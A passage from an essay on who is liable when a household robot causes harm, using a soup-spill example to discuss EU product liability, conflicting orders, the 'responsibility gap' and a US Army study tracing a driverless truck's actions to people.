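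The mother's carelessness would not reduce what the companies owe her daughter. Suppose the girl's losses are €60,000 and a court considers the mother a quarter to blame. The girl can still recover the whole €60,000 from the maker, although national law may let the maker reclaim €15,000 from the mother. If the soup had burned the mother instead, the court could reduce her compensation to €45,000.

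**The speaker.** The brother caused the accident in the sense that it wouldn't have happened if he had kept quiet, but that doesn't make him liable. He gave an ordinary order to a machine sold to take such orders, and he would probably have to pay only if he was careless, for instance if he saw the girl reaching for the pan and spoke anyway. If he had told the robot to swing the pan at her, he would be liable and perhaps guilty of a crime.

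In its 2017 resolution, the European Parliament suggested that people's liability should be in proportion to the instructions they had given the robot and to its autonomy, so that the more a robot was able to learn, the more responsibility whoever trained it would bear. This seems right for the brother. By saying only "Clear the table", he left nearly every decision to the robot, and so to the companies that had prepared it to decide. If he had told it exactly how to move its arm, he would have borne more of the responsibility.

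### Two orders at once

Peter Asaro, a philosopher who writes about robots and the law, has raised the puzzle of a robot that receives two conflicting orders. In the kitchen, for example, the brother tells the robot, "Clear the table." While it is lifting the pan of soup, the mother calls from the next room, "Come here, quickly." The robot turns at once and spills the soup. Each order was harmless on its own, and neither speaker knew about the other's.

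A court would not find that either speaker had been careless. Product law would treat the case as a question about the robot's design, even though the robot seems the obvious culprit because only it had received both orders. It is highly foreseeable that two people in a household will talk to the same robot, and somebody at the company decided, or failed to decide, what the robot should do with a second order while it was holding something hot.

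Machinery law already contains a simple ranking of this kind. Under the rules that apply until January 2027, a machine's stop control takes priority over its start controls. No one takes this to mean that a lathe respects the person who presses stop more than the person who presses start. The rule is harder to apply to a robot, because stopping may not be safe. If the mother sees the pan tilting and shouts "Stop!", a robot that freezes may pour the soup over her daughter. The designer has to decide what counts as a safe stop when the robot is carrying something.

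Product law doesn't resolve every conflict between orders. If the mother tells the robot to throw away a letter and her brother tells it to keep the letter, no safety standard determines which order the robot should follow. That depends on whose letter it is, and a robot that follows the wrong order has probably not injured anybody.

### The responsibility gap

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" for a problem that compensation alone does not solve. He started from the usual requirement that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they know enough about it and can control it. A machine that learns in use can change its behaviour, so it does some things for which neither its maker nor its operator meets that requirement. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility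 cannot close.

Under product liability, the maker has to pay whether or not it could have predicted the accident. Companies can insure against this and include the cost in the price. But having to pay doesn't mean the maker is to blame. The parents of a girl harmed in the accident may want somebody to admit having done wrong, which an insurance payment doesn't provide.

A better reply to Matthias is based on what the company decided earlier. The company could not have known that its robot would hit this particular pan, but it knew that kitchen robots would encounter unfamiliar pans. It could control how fast the arm moved near people, how much testing it did, and whether to sell the robot at all. The 2020 resolution is based on a similar idea, that whoever creates or maintains a risk should answer for the harm that follows. If the company took an unreasonable risk, people can blame it for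 that even if it did not foresee the spill.

This reply leaves a smaller gap when the company tested the robot thoroughly and nobody could reasonably have foreseen that kind of accident. Nobody is then to blame, but the same is true when a careful driver's new tyre bursts, and people call that bad luck. Somebody need not be to blame just because the robot appears to have decided something, though that appearance worries Bryson and may make a robot's mistake seem different. The difference is that such cases could arise more often with robots, because they will replace people who could have been responsible, as Boddington pointed out.

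Even the legal gap isn't completely closed. An injured person may fail to show that a defect was likely, or the company may have gone bankrupt. The directive also leaves out some kinds of loss, such as purely financial losses and damage to property used only for work. If the robot had destroyed a caterer's professional oven, the caterer would have to sue under another law.

In *Tracing Moral Agency in Robot Behavior* (2018), St Amant, Brewer and Fields of the US Army Research Laboratory try to show how people could trace a robot's behaviour to the humans responsible. They first argue that robots are not moral agents, because robots don't care about right and wrong and are hard to identify as individuals. A robot accused of a bad act might be an exact copy of the culprit, or might now run newer software.

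They then imagine a supply convoy in Iraq in which soldiers drive some of the trucks and the rest are driverless. Insurgents in the area are known to force convoys to stop and then ambush them, and the convoy has orders to stop only in an emergency. A young man steps into the road in front of a driverless truck. The truck detects him, hits him, brakes and reports what happened. It detects no gunfire, and a soldier comes back to help.

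For each of these events, St Amant and colleagues ask whether anyone could have predicted the moral significance of what the truck would do, and whether that person could have chosen something better. Nobody is accountable if the truck failed to see the man because of a sudden dust storm, but if it failed in ordinary conditions, the people who set up the operation are accountable. The designers share the responsibility if they didn't tell the commander what the sensors could miss. The researchers thus trace responsibility to the people who plan and carry out operations, those who build and check the robot, and those who design the procedures and training for working with it.

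The method is sensible, but the researchers applied it by hand to an invented case and left out the hardest version, in which the insurgents attack. The truck's response would then have depended on the commander's plans, the driver's choices and the designers' work together, and the researchers don't try to separate these. They also acknowledge that the soldiers in their case have training and a clear chain of command.

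Nobody has taught the brother in the kitchen what the robot can recognise or what it might do with a hot pan, and he is unlikely to read the manual before asking it to clear the table. The manufacturer therefore has to do most of the work that the army gives to trainers, and make the robot safe for a visitor who has never spoken to one.
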